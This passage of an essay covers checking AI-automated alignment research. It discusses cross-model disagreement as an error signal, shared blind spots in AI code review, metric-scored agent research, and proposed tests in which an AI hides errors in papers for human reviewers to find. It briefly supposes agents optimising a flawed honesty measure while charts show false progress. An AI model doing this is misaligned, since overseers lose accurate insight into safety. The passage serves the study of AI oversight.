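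An AI could also pick out the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but people would then have to trust its choice. Another suggestion is to have an agent write a small set of new papers that capture what the whole collection found. Developers could score these by how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This could give people much less to read, but even a perfect summary would repeat any errors in the original conclusions.

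### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Using models from different companies might make shared mistakes less common. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether one model could help detect another's errors without anyone knowing the right answers. They gave the second model the first one's answer and measured how surprising it found each token:

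surprise = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability that the second model gave to one of them. If it gave every token a 50% chance, the surprise is 2. If it gave every token a 1% chance, the surprise is 100. In one example, a Llama model confidently said that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability, which was a sign that something was wrong. (The right answer is 1941.)

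On the exam-style questions in MMLU, the second model assigned a lower probability to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a right one 72.7% of the time, averaged over pairs of models. The same comparison using the first model's uncertainty about its own answers gave only 59.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The lower figure is expected, because a model that is confident in a false answer shows little uncertainty about it.

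The method stopped working when both models were likely to make the same mistake. With one pair of almost equally accurate models on trivia questions, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana found that a stronger second model helped with trivia, where it needed to know facts that the first model didn't. On MMLU, a model of similar size from a different family could do as well as a stronger one.

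Disagreement between two models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, while agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The models in these tests had at most eight billion parameters and answered questions that people had already settled. The tests don't show whether larger models share more mistakes or fewer, or whether two models would detect the same flaw in a research project that takes weeks.

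In automated code review, a tool's approval adds little if the tool has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the pull request. The software company's records don't show how many errors its AI review tools missed.

### Human research has these problems too

One could reply to Bowkis and colleagues that human research has always had these problems. Human researchers share training, methods and fashionable theories, and they want reviewers to like their papers. Physicists believed in the aether for decades, and two NeurIPS committees can disagree about the same paper. If people accept research from imperfect humans, it may seem unfair to demand more from AI.

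Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research has these flaws, and say that people could make the same errors in a safety assessment. Their third premise is only a comparison of human and AI research, and they support it more with argument than with measurement. Nobody has counted how many serious errors reviewers missed in each of two large sets of papers, one human and one AI, of similar quality.

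AI research could also have advantages that this argument leaves out. An agent can repeat an experiment many times without getting bored, and developers can keep a complete record of what it did. In the shadow evaluations, the agents provided code to reproduce every result. Such records and code make it easier to find mistakes in how an experiment was run, but they help much less in judging whether it was the right experiment to run.

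The case for automation is strongest where a clear score can show whether an idea worked. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, the problem Burns and colleagues had studied. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a long project that a program could grade by testing how well the strong model performed. Wen and colleagues report that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison.

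This is real alignment research, and it suggests that AI agents can already be useful when people choose a good target for them. It is also much easier to check than the projects the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations, because a person can confirm, without following every idea the agents tried, that the strong model's score went up.

But someone had to choose the score, and someone still has to decide what a higher score means for the safety of a future system. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of these decisions. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty and other agents then spend months improving models on it, the flaw will affect all of their results, while people see steady progress on every chart.

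Developers could start by giving AI systems the research that is easy to score, while people still choose the targets. That would postpone the hardest judgements, but the people making them would have to rely on a growing amount of AI-written evidence. They would need time to understand it, and the software company's reviewers increasingly lacked that time.

### Testing the reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test how well people do this kind of review. In one, an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers, and a team of people with AI assistance tries to find them. Because the organisers know where the errors are, they can measure the team's false approval rate and see which kinds of error it misses most often.

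Another approach uses research questions that people settled after a model's training data ended. Teams who aren't experts in the field would try to answer these questions with AI agents, and the organisers would compare their conclusions with the known results. Varying how the teams worked would show which ways of reviewing AI research helped people reach the right answer. It could also show whether the teams noticed when several pieces of evidence depended on the same assumption.

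These experiments would provide numbers for a debate that currently has few. They might show that a small group with good tools can review far more AI research than the pessimists expect, or that reviewers miss most of the errors that matter. They would not cover the hardest case, because no one has finished a research project on how to make an AI safe when it is better at research than the people checking it.
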